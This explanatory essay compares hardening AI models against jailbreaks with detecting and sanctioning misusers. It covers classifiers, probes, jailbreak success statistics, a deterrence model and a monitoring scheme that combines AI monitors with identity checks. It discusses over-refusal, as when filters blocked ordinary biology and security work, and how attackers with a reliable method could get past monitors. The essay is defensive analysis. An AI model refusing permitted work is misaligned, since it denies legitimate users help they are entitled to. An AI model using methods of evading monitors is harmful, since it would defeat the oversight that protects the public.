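# Deterring jailbreak misuse: model hardening compared with detection and sanctions

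## What jailbreak misuse is and how it can be prevented

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an artificial intelligence (AI) model to give help its developer has forbidden. Developers train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions or working malware, and they add filters to stop what the training misses. Some people get past these barriers out of curiosity, others to report the weakness, and a few to get the instructions or the malware. Jailbreak misuse means using a jailbreak to do harm, so it covers only the last group. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, similarly define misuse of AI as a person deliberately using the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes.

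A developer can try to prevent jailbreak misuse in two ways, which rest on quite different ideas of what stops people. It can change the model so that jailbreaks fail more often or take more work, or it can catch more of the people who attempt them and penalize them by closing their accounts, suing them or reporting them to the police.

### Hosted and open-weight models

Both approaches work best when the developer keeps control of the model. A hosted model runs on computers controlled by the developer or a partner company. Users reach it over the internet, through an app or a programming interface (API), and usually need an account. Hadley (2026) explains in *Guardrails Under Test* that this arrangement lets the developer update, restrict or withdraw the model, and see who is using it and for what.

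Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has them and a powerful enough computer can run the model without an account or monitoring by the developer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that releasing a model this way is irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies, and that users can remove its safeguards much more easily than those of a closed model. A developer can still harden an open-weight model before release, for instance by keeping dangerous material out of the training data, but afterwards it has no logs to read and no accounts to ban. Open-weight models matter for deterrence chiefly because people can use them to avoid the detection and sanctions they could face on a closed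 model.

### Who attempts jailbreaks

The threat of sanctions deters only people who have something to lose, and people who attempt jailbreaks differ greatly in what they could lose.

A curious user who wants to see whether a chatbot will swear or play the villain has little to gain, so a few failed attempts or a stern warning will probably stop them. Security researchers are more persistent but do no harm. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 expert-guided ones on models from four developers, on subjects that included chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and privately sent the developers the unredacted transcripts. In a provider's logs, traffic like this could easily look like an attack. Researchers also tend to work under their own names and need their accounts, so quick bans may deter them more than they deter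 criminals. Bengio and colleagues warn that enforcement against malicious users can hinder useful safety research.

Petty fraudsters are motivated by money but make little of it. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (2026), a study of data from the cybercrime underground, found early use of AI mainly in existing large-scale, low-profit schemes and in fraud, for tasks such as running bot farms and writing approach emails. It found little sign that AI had widely disrupted the technical side of cybercrime. Someone working on thin margins should be sensitive to anything that reduces them, whether extra labour or a lost account.

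Organised criminals have more at stake and more ways to shift the risk to others. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. One attacker used a stolen AI access key for roughly three weeks. Closing the account behind that key would have penalised its rightful owner.

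State operators have less to fear from foreign law. The same report describes a Russian-speaking operator who targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. A foreign indictment does little to deter someone whose own government wants the work done, and a ban only delays such an operator until they get another account.

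The last group is people planning mass violence. Timm and colleagues cite cases in which lone actors used models to plan shootings and bombings, and others in which terrorist groups used them in combat and daily operations. An attacker who expects to die, or has accepted life in prison, will hardly be deterred by losing an account. Catching such people early still matters a great deal because it can stop the attack.

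A provider sees accounts and has to guess at the person behind each one. Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that technical skill no longer separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones, but orchestration does. Orchestration is roughly how far the actor gets AI to run the steps of an attack together. Not every misuser needs a jailbreak. When two units linked to Iranian security agencies used Claude to build surveillance software, the model refused their explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but complied with many of their requests for software tools. Catching this kind of misuse depends on someone noticing what the account is for.

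### Hardening, detection and sanctions

Hardening is any change that makes a jailbreak less likely to succeed or more laborious. Shah and colleagues describe two kinds that act on the model itself: training it to refuse harmful requests even under pressure, and removing the dangerous capability altogether. They say removal has so far proved elusive and might damage legitimate uses too much to be practical. Developers can also filter the model's inputs and outputs.

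Hardening has had measurable effects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported for the UK government's AI Security Institute that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, although every system could still be jailbroken eventually. By July 2026, Timm and colleagues had found that the cost of a broadly effective jailbreak differed more than a hundredfold between leading models. They found no such jailbreak for two of the four flagship models in their main comparison. They left out the more complex attacks that adapt to a model's responses, so this does not prove security, but it does mean that cheap, widely known methods no longer work everywhere.

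Detection means finding misuse or attempted misuse, by automated monitoring or human review, and tying it to an account or a person. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company's investigators follow up worrying activity found by automated tools, staff, outside partners or public sources. They establish what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, identify the user. A sanction is a penalty imposed on a detected misuser. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview from the time of GPT-4, lists warnings, temporary cuts in access and bans as the sanctions a provider can impose alone. Lawsuits and prosecutions require a court.

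A sanction can reduce misuse through deterrence or incapacitation, which people often confuse. Deterrence means that people refrain from misuse because they fear the penalty. Incapacitation means removing their ability to misuse the system, for example by banning them. It doesn't depend on fear or forethought, so it can stop even someone who ignored a warning. But a ban fails if the person can easily get a new account.

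In May 2026, Anthropic investigated a request for help with a grant application that a filter for dangerous biology had blocked. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways relevant to how it spreads and escapes immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days, so the ban had neither deterred nor incapacitated the operator. The platform was also using other, more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. This is displacement, in which misuse moves to another model, provider or method instead of stopping. It is less clear whether the scientists' use was misuse at all, because Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm, and the same work could help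 develop a vaccine. If they were legitimate, the block was a false positive, meaning a legitimate user or request wrongly flagged as misuse.

### A rule for when a person tries

These pieces can be combined into one calculation using a model from an essay the economist Gary Becker first published in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility (satisfaction, weighted by probability) exceeds what the person could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. On this view, criminals need not have unusual motives, but what they stand to gain and lose differs from what other people do.

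Becker writes the expected utility of an offence as

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the gain from the offence, f is the punishment expressed in money, p is the probability of conviction, and U converts money into satisfaction. Suppose the offender is risk neutral, so that every unit of money counts the same and U drops out. The expression then shrinks to Y − p × f. The term p × f is the expected penalty: the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size. A one-in-ten chance of a fine of 1,000 is an expected penalty of 100.

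A jailbreak adds two complications. The gain is uncertain, because the attempt may fail, and the attempt takes effort either way. So let S be the chance of success, B the benefit if it succeeds, C the effort, p the chance that someone catches and penalises the person, F the penalty, and V the value of the person's best alternative. In the spirit of Becker's model, though the formula is not Becker's own, a person tries a hosted model if

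S × B − C − p × F > V

Hardening a model makes jailbreaks less likely to succeed and increases the effort they take. Detection raises the chance that a misuser is caught, and sanctions raise the penalty. Capable open-weight models and rival hosted models with weaker safeguards give misusers a better alternative to jailbreaking the hardened model.

In this invented example, B = 1,000, S = 0.5, C = 100, p = 0.05, F = 2,000 and V = 250. The expected benefit is 500. Subtracting 100 for effort and 100 for the expected penalty leaves 300, which is more than V, so the person tries. The table shows the effect of changing one value at a time.

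| Change | S × B | C | p × F | Value of trying | Choice when V = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 100 | 100 | 300 | Tries the hosted model |
| p doubled to 0.10 | 500 | 100 | 200 | 200 | Turns to the alternative |
| F doubled to 4,000 | 500 | 100 | 200 | 200 | Turns to the alternative |
| S halved to 0.25 | 250 | 100 | 100 | 50 | Turns to the alternative |

Doubling either the chance of a penalty or its size is enough to drive this person off the hosted model, but not to make them desist. If the alternative worth 250 is an open-weight model, the harm goes ahead there. Hardening has the same limit, since halving S cuts the value of trying to 50 and the person leaves for the same alternative. Displacement is therefore a problem for both approaches, though whether misusers actually move is an empirical question. If there were no alternative (V = 0), this person would give up only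 once the value of trying fell to zero, which would take a fourfold rise in p, F or C, or a fall in S to 0.2.

Halving S removes 250 and doubling p removes only 100 because the example starts with a large expected benefit and a small expected penalty. If p started at 0.3, doubling it would remove more than halving S, so the table does not show that hardening is the stronger tool.

The size of B matters more. If B is raised to 10,000, for a spy or a zealot, the value of trying becomes 4,800. Doubling the penalty lowers that value by only 100. Halving S lowers it by 2,500, but S would have to fall below 0.045 before this person looked elsewhere. Ordinary penalties therefore have little effect on people who want the result very badly, and hardening has to be close to complete to deter them.

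One important assumption behind the rule is that the chance of being caught (p) and the size of the penalty (F) are interchangeable. A 5 per cent chance of losing 2,000 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 1,000 carry the same expected penalty, so the rule treats them as equal deterrents. Becker shows that this is right only for a risk-neutral offender. Someone who dislikes risk fears the rarer, heavier penalty more, and someone who enjoys risk fears the likelier one more. Catching people is expensive and raising a fine costs little, so if offenders were risk neutral, the least costly policy in Becker's model would be to catch almost nobody and punish those few ruinously. An AI provider could not follow that policy, because the heaviest penalty it can impose on its own is usually a ban, so it can only try to raise p. This limit may not matter much. *Criminal Deterrence*, a review of the economic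 research by Chalfin and McCrary (2017), finds far less evidence that crime responds to the severity of punishment than that it responds to police.

The other assumption is that the person calculates at all and has a fair idea of the numbers. A provider that catches half of all misusers deters nobody if misusers believe it catches none. Later sections test both assumptions.

### Three positions

Some would harden the model first. Raising C and lowering S works even on people who do not fear sanctions, and it acts before any harm is done. The recommendations of Timm and colleagues lean toward this approach, since they all concern stronger screening, training and testing.

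Others would prioritise catching and penalising misusers. They can point to the chikungunya case, where the content of a request did not show whether it was dangerous, but knowing who was asking might have. Anthropic concluded from its biological cases that a filter alone cannot both allow the good uses and prevent the bad ones, and that only trusted users should get the most advanced biological capabilities. That implies some form of identity verification, which ties an account to a real person or organisation through documents or similar proof. Banks call this "know your customer", or KYC.

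The remaining position is to do both at once, as Shah and colleagues propose when they combine refusal training with monitoring and restricted access.

The three disagree about whether the threat of punishment deters people who attempt jailbreaks, how often providers catch them, how much identity checks burden innocent users, and whether misusers who are refused or banned give up or move to a model that nobody polices.

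## The case for hardening the model first

People who would harden the model first begin by noting that a refusal comes before the harm, while a ban or prosecution usually comes after at least some of it. That delay may be tolerable with a fraud scheme, since a ban can still protect later victims, but it is not tolerable with a biological weapon.

A refusal also works against people a ban would not deter, such as state operators and attackers who expect to die. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

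Hardening also doesn't require the provider to know who is asking, and providers often don't know. On June 12, 2026, the US government applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which required the company to cut off foreign nationals. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. A refusal based only on the content of a request avoids this problem.

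Mistakes in filtering also do less harm than mistakes in sanctioning. A filter makes many mistakes, but each one denies an innocent user a single answer. On Fable 5 the user may still get an answer, because a less capable Claude model takes over the blocked request. A user who is mistakenly banned loses an account and whatever work depends on it, and a mistaken report to the police could do far more harm.

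All of this assumes that hardening works. Developers rely on several layers, which tend to fail in different ways.

### Refusal training and data removal

In refusal training, the developer gives the model harmful requests, many of them disguised, and rewards it for declining. Much of this work is now automated, with one model writing jailbreaks and another learning to withstand them. OpenAI calls its main attacker model GPT-Red. The company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) credits this kind of training with much of GPT-6 Astra's resistance to jailbreaks.

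A new version of a model can stop refusing dangerous requests that earlier versions refused. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risk, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on requests for help in getting dangerous DNA orders past manufacturers' screening. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), one version refused only 2.1 per cent of these requests when OpenAI switched off its biological filters. Earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported the problem on October 30 and had updated versions to test a week later. The corrected model refused every request. With the filters on, every version had refused every request, so the failure would not have reached the public through this route. It would still have mattered if someone got past the filters, or for trusted users for whom OpenAI had turned them off.

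The problem also appeared outside biology. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it adjusted the refusal boundaries of both GPT-6.2 models after seeing them resist jailbreaks less well. Developers have to retest refusal training with each release.

A more drastic method is to remove dangerous material from the training data, such as documents that explain how to make a virus more transmissible. In principle this is better than refusal, because no jailbreak can extract what the model never learned. But a capable model may work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary science, or read it in documents that the user supplies. The removed papers also explain how to make vaccines. These difficulties help explain why Shah and colleagues were doubtful about removing capabilities.

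Anthropic gets a similar effect without retraining the model. When a request to Fable 5 triggers its biology filter, the system redirects it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology and so can provide less help with a harmful request.

### Filters on inputs and outputs

The filters around Anthropic's models were developed from a system described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). These classifiers are smaller AI models that sort text into allowed and forbidden. The developer writes a "constitution", a set of rules defining the two categories, then generates artificial examples from these rules and trains the classifier on them. To change what the filter blocks, the developer rewrites the rules and retrains the classifier.

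The 2025 system used one classifier for prompts and another for responses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that it required 23 per cent more computation and refused 0.38 per cent of real traffic, which limited its practical use. Because the second classifier read only the response, it also missed responses that look harmless alone and are dangerous only as answers to a particular prompt.

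Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic therefore built an "exchange classifier", which judges the response in light of the prompt while the model is still writing. It missed fewer jailbreaks but took 50% more compute to run. To reduce the compute, they put a lighter classifier in front of it. The lighter classifier passes suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier and refuses nothing itself, so it can raise many false alarms without users noticing.

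In the final version the cheap stage is a linear probe. As the protected model writes, it produces large sets of internal numbers, and the probe takes a weighted sum of them. The model has computed these numbers already, so reading them costs almost nothing. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier scores the exchange as well, and the system combines the two:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

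Each z is a score that rises with the estimated chance that the exchange is harmful. If the combined score is too high, the system blocks the response. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they miss less than either does alone. Anthropic ran this system silently on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent, or one in 2,000, for refusal.

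### Patches and bounties

Developers also repair filters after release. The government imposed export controls on Fable 5 because researchers at Amazon had found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and the government lifted the controls 18 days after imposing them. However, the new classifier raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging.

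The original flaw may not have mattered much, because an attacker would have gained little from jailbreaking Fable 5 to get this demonstration. Every other model Anthropic tested on the same task could write it, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5.

Bounty programmes are meant to help developers learn of such flaws before criminals find them. OpenAI's programme for GPT-5.5, which Mowshowitz describes in *GPT 5.5*, let selected researchers submit universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that work on a wide range of forbidden requests. Anthropic accepts reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

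A developer with many jailbreak reports has to decide which to fix first. Anthropic has drafted a 0-to-4 severity scale with its industry partners. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. In one of the company's examples, a jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021 but would score zero today, because every scanner now detects the flaw. This approach is sensible, and it means that readers learn very little from a headline about a "jailbroken" model unless they also know what the attacker gained.

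### How testers measure robustness

The simplest measure is the success rate, the share of jailbreak attempts that get a harmful answer. In an early round of testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, four models gave harmful answers in 90 to 100 per cent of cases when testers repeated basic attacks five times, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was refusing 91.5 per cent of the requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

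But an attacker can try again. If each attempt failed independently with probability r, all n attempts would fail with probability rⁿ. A model with r = 0.59 would withstand ten attempts in a row about 0.5 per cent of the time, and one with r = 0.915 about 41 per cent of the time. That is a large improvement, but the attacker would still be more likely than not to succeed within ten tries. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failure and some requests are harder to jailbreak than others, so these figures are only illustrative.

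For this reason OpenAI also runs a test in which an automated attacker adapts to the model's answers over several turns, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt within a set limit. Astra did better on this test than earlier models, against attackers very different from those used in its training. OpenAI also uses a fixed set of prompts, but that comparison favors Astra because attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat its predecessors. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, which let OpenAI check that Astra had not just learned one attacker's habits. Both tests run without the product's filters, so they understate how hard the product is to jailbreak.

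Testers also count the hours an expert needs to jailbreak a model. Davies and the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* both give a roughly 40-fold rise on this measure, but the improvement is uneven. On one model, Davies said, the institute needed about five hours to get answers about biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The same product may therefore have much weaker safeguards against fraud than against poisoning.

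Davies found that more capable models were not much harder to jailbreak. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance, and Davies attributed gains in resistance to effort and investment. This supports hardening first because it suggests that a developer with weak safeguards could improve them by spending more, without waiting for a better model.

A jailbreak that works for a whole project is more useful to an attacker than one that gets a single answer, so the most demanding tests measure whether testers can find universal jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues gave their testers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Other AI models graded the answers against a checklist, counting an answer as harmful if it met at least half as many points as an unprotected model's answer. A jailbreak that succeeded on more than five questions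 was a "high-risk vulnerability", and one that succeeded on all eight was universal.

| System | Running cost (older system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found by the testers | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | Four, after 27 hours on average | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | One, after 100 hours | 0.038% |
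| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | None | 0.036% |
| Two-stage system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | None | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is indisputable, but the gain in robustness is less certain than it looks in the table. At the older system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about four high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and would produce one or none roughly 12 per cent of the time by chance. The questions and the payments to testers also changed between rounds. Still, testers found only one high-risk vulnerability in about 1,700 hours of work on the final system, and they found it after 30 hours.

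Some jailbreaks also make the model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of them on Claude Opus 4 with a set of difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent under one and to 32.3 per cent under the other. Hardening can therefore lower B, the benefit of a successful jailbreak in the decision rule, as well as the chance of success. But the gap between the two results suggests that an attacker who keeps looking may find a jailbreak that reduces accuracy less.

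### The state of the defences in late 2026

Skilled testers still bypass model safeguards. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. That spring the institute's testers got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Davies had reported seven hours the year before, but the tests used different models and may have covered different subjects, so the two figures are not enough to tell whether progress has stalled.

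Anthropic said at the end of June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, although expert testers were still trying. It also said that full robustness is probably impossible for any AI model. US government testers examined the safeguards before and after the June repair and, according to the company, agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

Comparing developers is harder than tracking one over time. Google DeepMind evaluates its Gemini models under its Frontier Safety Framework and, like OpenAI and Anthropic, publishes the results in its own safety reports. Each company chooses its own questions and definition of success, so OpenAI's 91.5 per cent cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's one vulnerability in 198,000 queries. Outside testers who attack several companies' models are a better guide, and they find large differences. The UK government's *Inaugural report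 pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* notes that protection still varies between companies, as the hundredfold range in Timm and colleagues' results also indicates.

### What over-refusal costs

Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. An attacker whose jailbreak gets slightly past the filter then gets answers only to harmless requests, and so gains nothing of value. Widening the margin makes the model safer but also turns away more innocent people.

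For Fable 5 the margin was very wide. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, including ordinary ones about symptoms and lab results. In August it narrowed the filter, which in its tests cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. By Anthropic's later standard, most of what the first filter blocked was safe to answer. Anthropic defends the choice by saying that a better filter would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

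The update did little for professional biologists. Fable 5 still diverted requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so researchers could not use it for drug development. Useful and dangerous knowledge overlap in these fields. For example, to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the components of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request to repeat that kind of work looks much the same whether it comes from a drug researcher or from someone who wants to poison people.

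Security researchers have a similar complaint. Fable 5's filters are meant to block penetration testing, in which a specialist attacks a client's systems with permission, and exploit writing, which defenders need to prove that a flaw is real. Anthropic concedes that this is everyday professional work, and that only the person's identity and authority distinguish it from crime, but it intends to block the work until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. Hardening can work without regard to who the user is, which helps against attackers but also shuts out the people best placed to fix the flaws that attackers exploit.

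OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-6 Astra. It expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run, and warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including some not directly related to security. It gave a small group of testers first access to the most advanced security functions. In November it introduced a separate model for security research. *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes this model and OpenAI's plans to expand access for trusted defenders. Such programmes reduce the harm from over-refusal, but only by making access depend on the user's identity again.

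Supporters of hardening can fairly reply that its drawbacks are shrinking. The refusal rate of Anthropic's classifiers dropped from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent between the 2025 system and its successor. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra safer than earlier models on harmful requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones, so a developer does not always have to trade one for the other. However, averages across all traffic don't show which users are refused most. Few people ask a chatbot about virology, so a filter could refuse every virologist and still have a tiny overall refusal rate.

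### The determined expert

The main objection is that hardening fails against the people who matter most, since Davies reported that experts could still jailbreak every system eventually. A barrier that takes seven hours, or even a hundred, to break will hardly stop a state laboratory or a well-funded gang that can hire such experts.

Most would-be misusers are not experts. A safeguard that takes ten minutes to bypass stops almost nobody, but one that takes a specialist a full working day should stop most people without that training. These people also need the model's help most. An expert in biological weapons who can also defeat the filters may have less use for a chatbot's advice than a novice with neither skill.

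Cunningham and colleagues' results provide some evidence for this. Participants in their bounty programme sent 569,000 queries to the two-stage system and found no universal jailbreak. Expert testers outside the programme found some with substantial effort and automated tools. The test did not measure how many novices give up, but it would be odd if they did better than the bounty participants, who were motivated and presumably capable.

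Sharing could undo the reply. An expert needs to find a jailbreak only once, and if they publish it, others only have to copy it. The hours that testers report measure the effort of finding a jailbreak, which may be far higher than the effort of using one. Anthropic's severity scale therefore includes a score for how easily someone can obtain a technique, and one of Anthropic's risk reports treats publicly known universal jailbreaks as a threat in their own right. Automation can also reduce the effort, because a tool that finds jailbreaks can let a novice do what would otherwise take an expert's skill.

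Developers can make a published jailbreak less useful by fixing it quickly. A technique that works for two days is much less useful than one that works for a year, particularly to someone whose project needs many answers over several weeks. OpenAI runs a round-the-clock programme to investigate and fix new findings, and Anthropic is setting up a team to watch for reports at all hours. Both depend on hearing about the jailbreak, so a skilled attacker who finds one and keeps quiet can go on using it until someone notices, perhaps from the failed attempts that led up to it. Even then, hardening alone gives the provider no way to act against the attacker.

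## The case for catching and penalising misusers

If a provider only refuses harmful requests, an attacker can keep trying, and each attempt makes eventual success more likely. Banning or reporting the attackers it catches makes persistence risky, because every attempt is another chance to be caught. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a January 2024 essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, builds a complete defence on this idea. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood wrote most of the essay, which came out when Claude 2 and GPT-4 were current.

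The essay is about how a company could sell access to a future model capable of helping someone build a biological weapon, even if jailbreaks kept working. Models have largely reached that level of capability. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 system card*, the company treats all three models in that family as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk.

The case depends on how much help a would-be bioterrorist needs. Redwood Research pictures a small team without top experts, perhaps like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons in the 1990s. Such a team would keep getting stuck and would need many hours of the kind of advice that human experts refuse to give. Getting that advice from a model would probably take hundreds of queries, and possibly thousands.

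### How the proposal works

The provider first removes synthetic biology and virology from its main model's training data, then checks that the model is weak in biology. If some customers need those subjects, it trains a second model on the removed material and offers it through a separate interface. The remaining measures apply only to that interface, so most users never encounter them.

To use the biology endpoint, a customer has to prove who they are, for instance with a passport. This know-your-customer (KYC) check makes it hard to open a second account and gives the police a name. Queries cost more, perhaps five times the normal price, which pays for the monitoring and discourages people who don't need the biology. The provider also trains the model to refuse questions about bioterrorism, but only to about the standard of GPT-4 or Claude 2, and the scheme relies little on these refusals.

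Several AI monitors, which Redwood calls an ensemble, then check the traffic, in the hope that a disguise that fools one will not fool them all. One monitor might be as capable as the model it watches and another deliberately less so. Some might see only the question, only the answer, or a paraphrase. Hiding part of the text makes a monitor harder to fool but worse at its normal job. The monitors look for attempted jailbreaks as well as bioterrorism, and may consider the user's earlier queries and stated reason for wanting access. This kind of monitoring is now ordinary practice, at least in outline. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes separate checks on inputs and outputs as standard for the most advanced models.

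Expert human auditors read the queries that the monitors rate most suspicious, perhaps the top 1 per cent, and possibly a random sample of the rest. Review takes time, so the provider can pause accounts with many queries waiting. If the auditors find evidence of bioterrorism, the provider permanently bans the user, refers them to the FBI and considers suing them for breach of contract. It may also temporarily ban their close associates. An attempted jailbreak is enough for a permanent ban and possibly a lawsuit, whatever the user's purpose, so security researchers would presumably need the provider's approval first.

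Before relying on the defence, the provider asks several teams of biologists and AI experts to try to beat it. The teams know its general design but not necessarily the details. The defence passes if the provider is very likely to catch any team that makes about 50 varied bioterrorism queries.

### The calculation

Suppose the auditors can afford to read only 0.1 per cent of queries, a weapon takes 100 queries, and the system catches each harmful query with a probability of just 5 per cent. If q is the chance of catching one query and n is the number of queries, the chance of catching the person at least once is

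1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With Redwood's figures, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent. A monitor that misses 19 out of 20 harmful queries still catches nearly everyone who needs to make 100 of them. On average it catches them at about the 20th query, before they have done most of the work.

Other values give very different results:

| Chance of catching each query | 5 queries | 20 queries | 100 queries | 500 queries |
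|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% | 99.3% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% | 67% | 98.8% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The argument is much stronger for long projects than for short ones. If each query has a 5 per cent chance of being detected, someone who needs only 20 queries has a better than one-in-three chance of finishing unnoticed. Redwood admits in a footnote that between 1 and 30 queries might be dangerous if the model occasionally gave a very good answer, such as a strong overall plan or a pointer to the ideal source. It doubts that this would help much, but says the argument might depend on this point.

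That doubt is harder to dismiss now than it was in 2024, because a more capable model may give the same help in fewer answers and an AI agent can work for hours on one instruction. But such an agent takes many separate steps, and a monitor can check each of them. The provider would then have more chances to catch misuse than the number of user instructions suggests.

The calculation also changes the invented example of the decision rule, in which p was 0.05. If that person needed 100 queries, with a 5 per cent risk of being caught on each, p for the whole project would be 0.994 and the expected penalty would rise from 100 to almost 2,000, twice what success is worth to them. Monitoring would stop even the zealot who values success at 10,000 and hardly notices the penalty. If being caught ends the project, the zealot's chance of success cannot exceed 0.006, far below the 0.045 at which they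 would look elsewhere. A zealot who didn't know the odds would go ahead and almost certainly fail, stopped by incapacitation alone.

### When the odds are worse than they look

The formula assumes that each query has an independent 5 per cent chance of being caught, but real attackers reuse what works. Suppose half of them have a method that the monitor always misses, while it catches the other half with a probability of 10 per cent per query. The average is still 5 per cent, so a test that pooled everyone's queries would give the figure Redwood used. But the provider would catch none of those using the reliable method and almost all of the others, about 50 per cent in total, and a longer project would not improve its chances. Redwood acknowledges that its proposal fails if a user can consistently fool the monitors as well as the model, and hopes that nobody gets enough attempts to learn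 how before a ban. The proposed test, which follows a whole team through 50 queries, is therefore much more informative than an average detection rate.

The 5 per cent also has to cover both a monitor flagging the query and a human then recognising it as misuse. The chikungunya case showed that recognising misuse can be hard even after an investigation.

The risk of being flagged grows with each query for innocent users, as it does for guilty ones. If the monitors flag 0.1 per cent of harmless queries at random, a legitimate researcher who makes 100 queries has about a 10 per cent chance that an auditor will read at least one of them. After 1,000 queries the chance is 63 per cent. Banning users automatically on every flag would therefore be intolerable, so a monitor this sensitive is usable only with human audits.

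The number of attackers is a further problem. If 200 attackers each have a 0.6 per cent chance of getting through, about one would be expected to succeed, and the chance that at least one does is roughly 70 per cent. Redwood proposes a tripwire that would require the provider to shut the endpoint or make its monitoring much more reliable if more than three FBI investigations into attempted bioweapons were open because of its models. This is reasonable if the attackers arrive over months and fail separately, because the first few arrests would come long before most of the others had finished. It does not help if they share a method that the monitors miss, because nobody would be caught and no investigations would open to trigger it.

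There is also the matter of what happens after a catch. Redwood treats it as the end of the project. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, take a more modest view, in which a ban costs the misuser time. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a set level, and theirs concerns novices with less than $30,000 who would spend at least two weeks on an attempt. If such a person makes Q harmful requests a day, r requests take r/Q days on an unprotected model. With safeguards they take

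r/Q + E(r)

where E(r) is the time spent getting around the safeguards. One test team measures how long jailbreaking takes, and another measures how long it takes to regain access after a ban. The developer adds the results and asks how many novices would be willing to spend that long.

If each query carries a 5 per cent chance of a ban and a banned person can always come back, they will be banned about five times in 100 queries. Those bans will delay them by about five hours if a new account takes an hour to set up, or five months if it takes a new identity and a month of waiting. Redwood's 99.4 per cent is the chance of catching someone at least once. It equals the chance of stopping them only if the first ban or arrest is final, which is why the proposal involves asking users for passports.

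Clymer and colleagues also assume that attempts are independent, and they concede that their safety case is hard to make when a few requests can cause significant harm.

### Cybercrime, privacy and open-weight models

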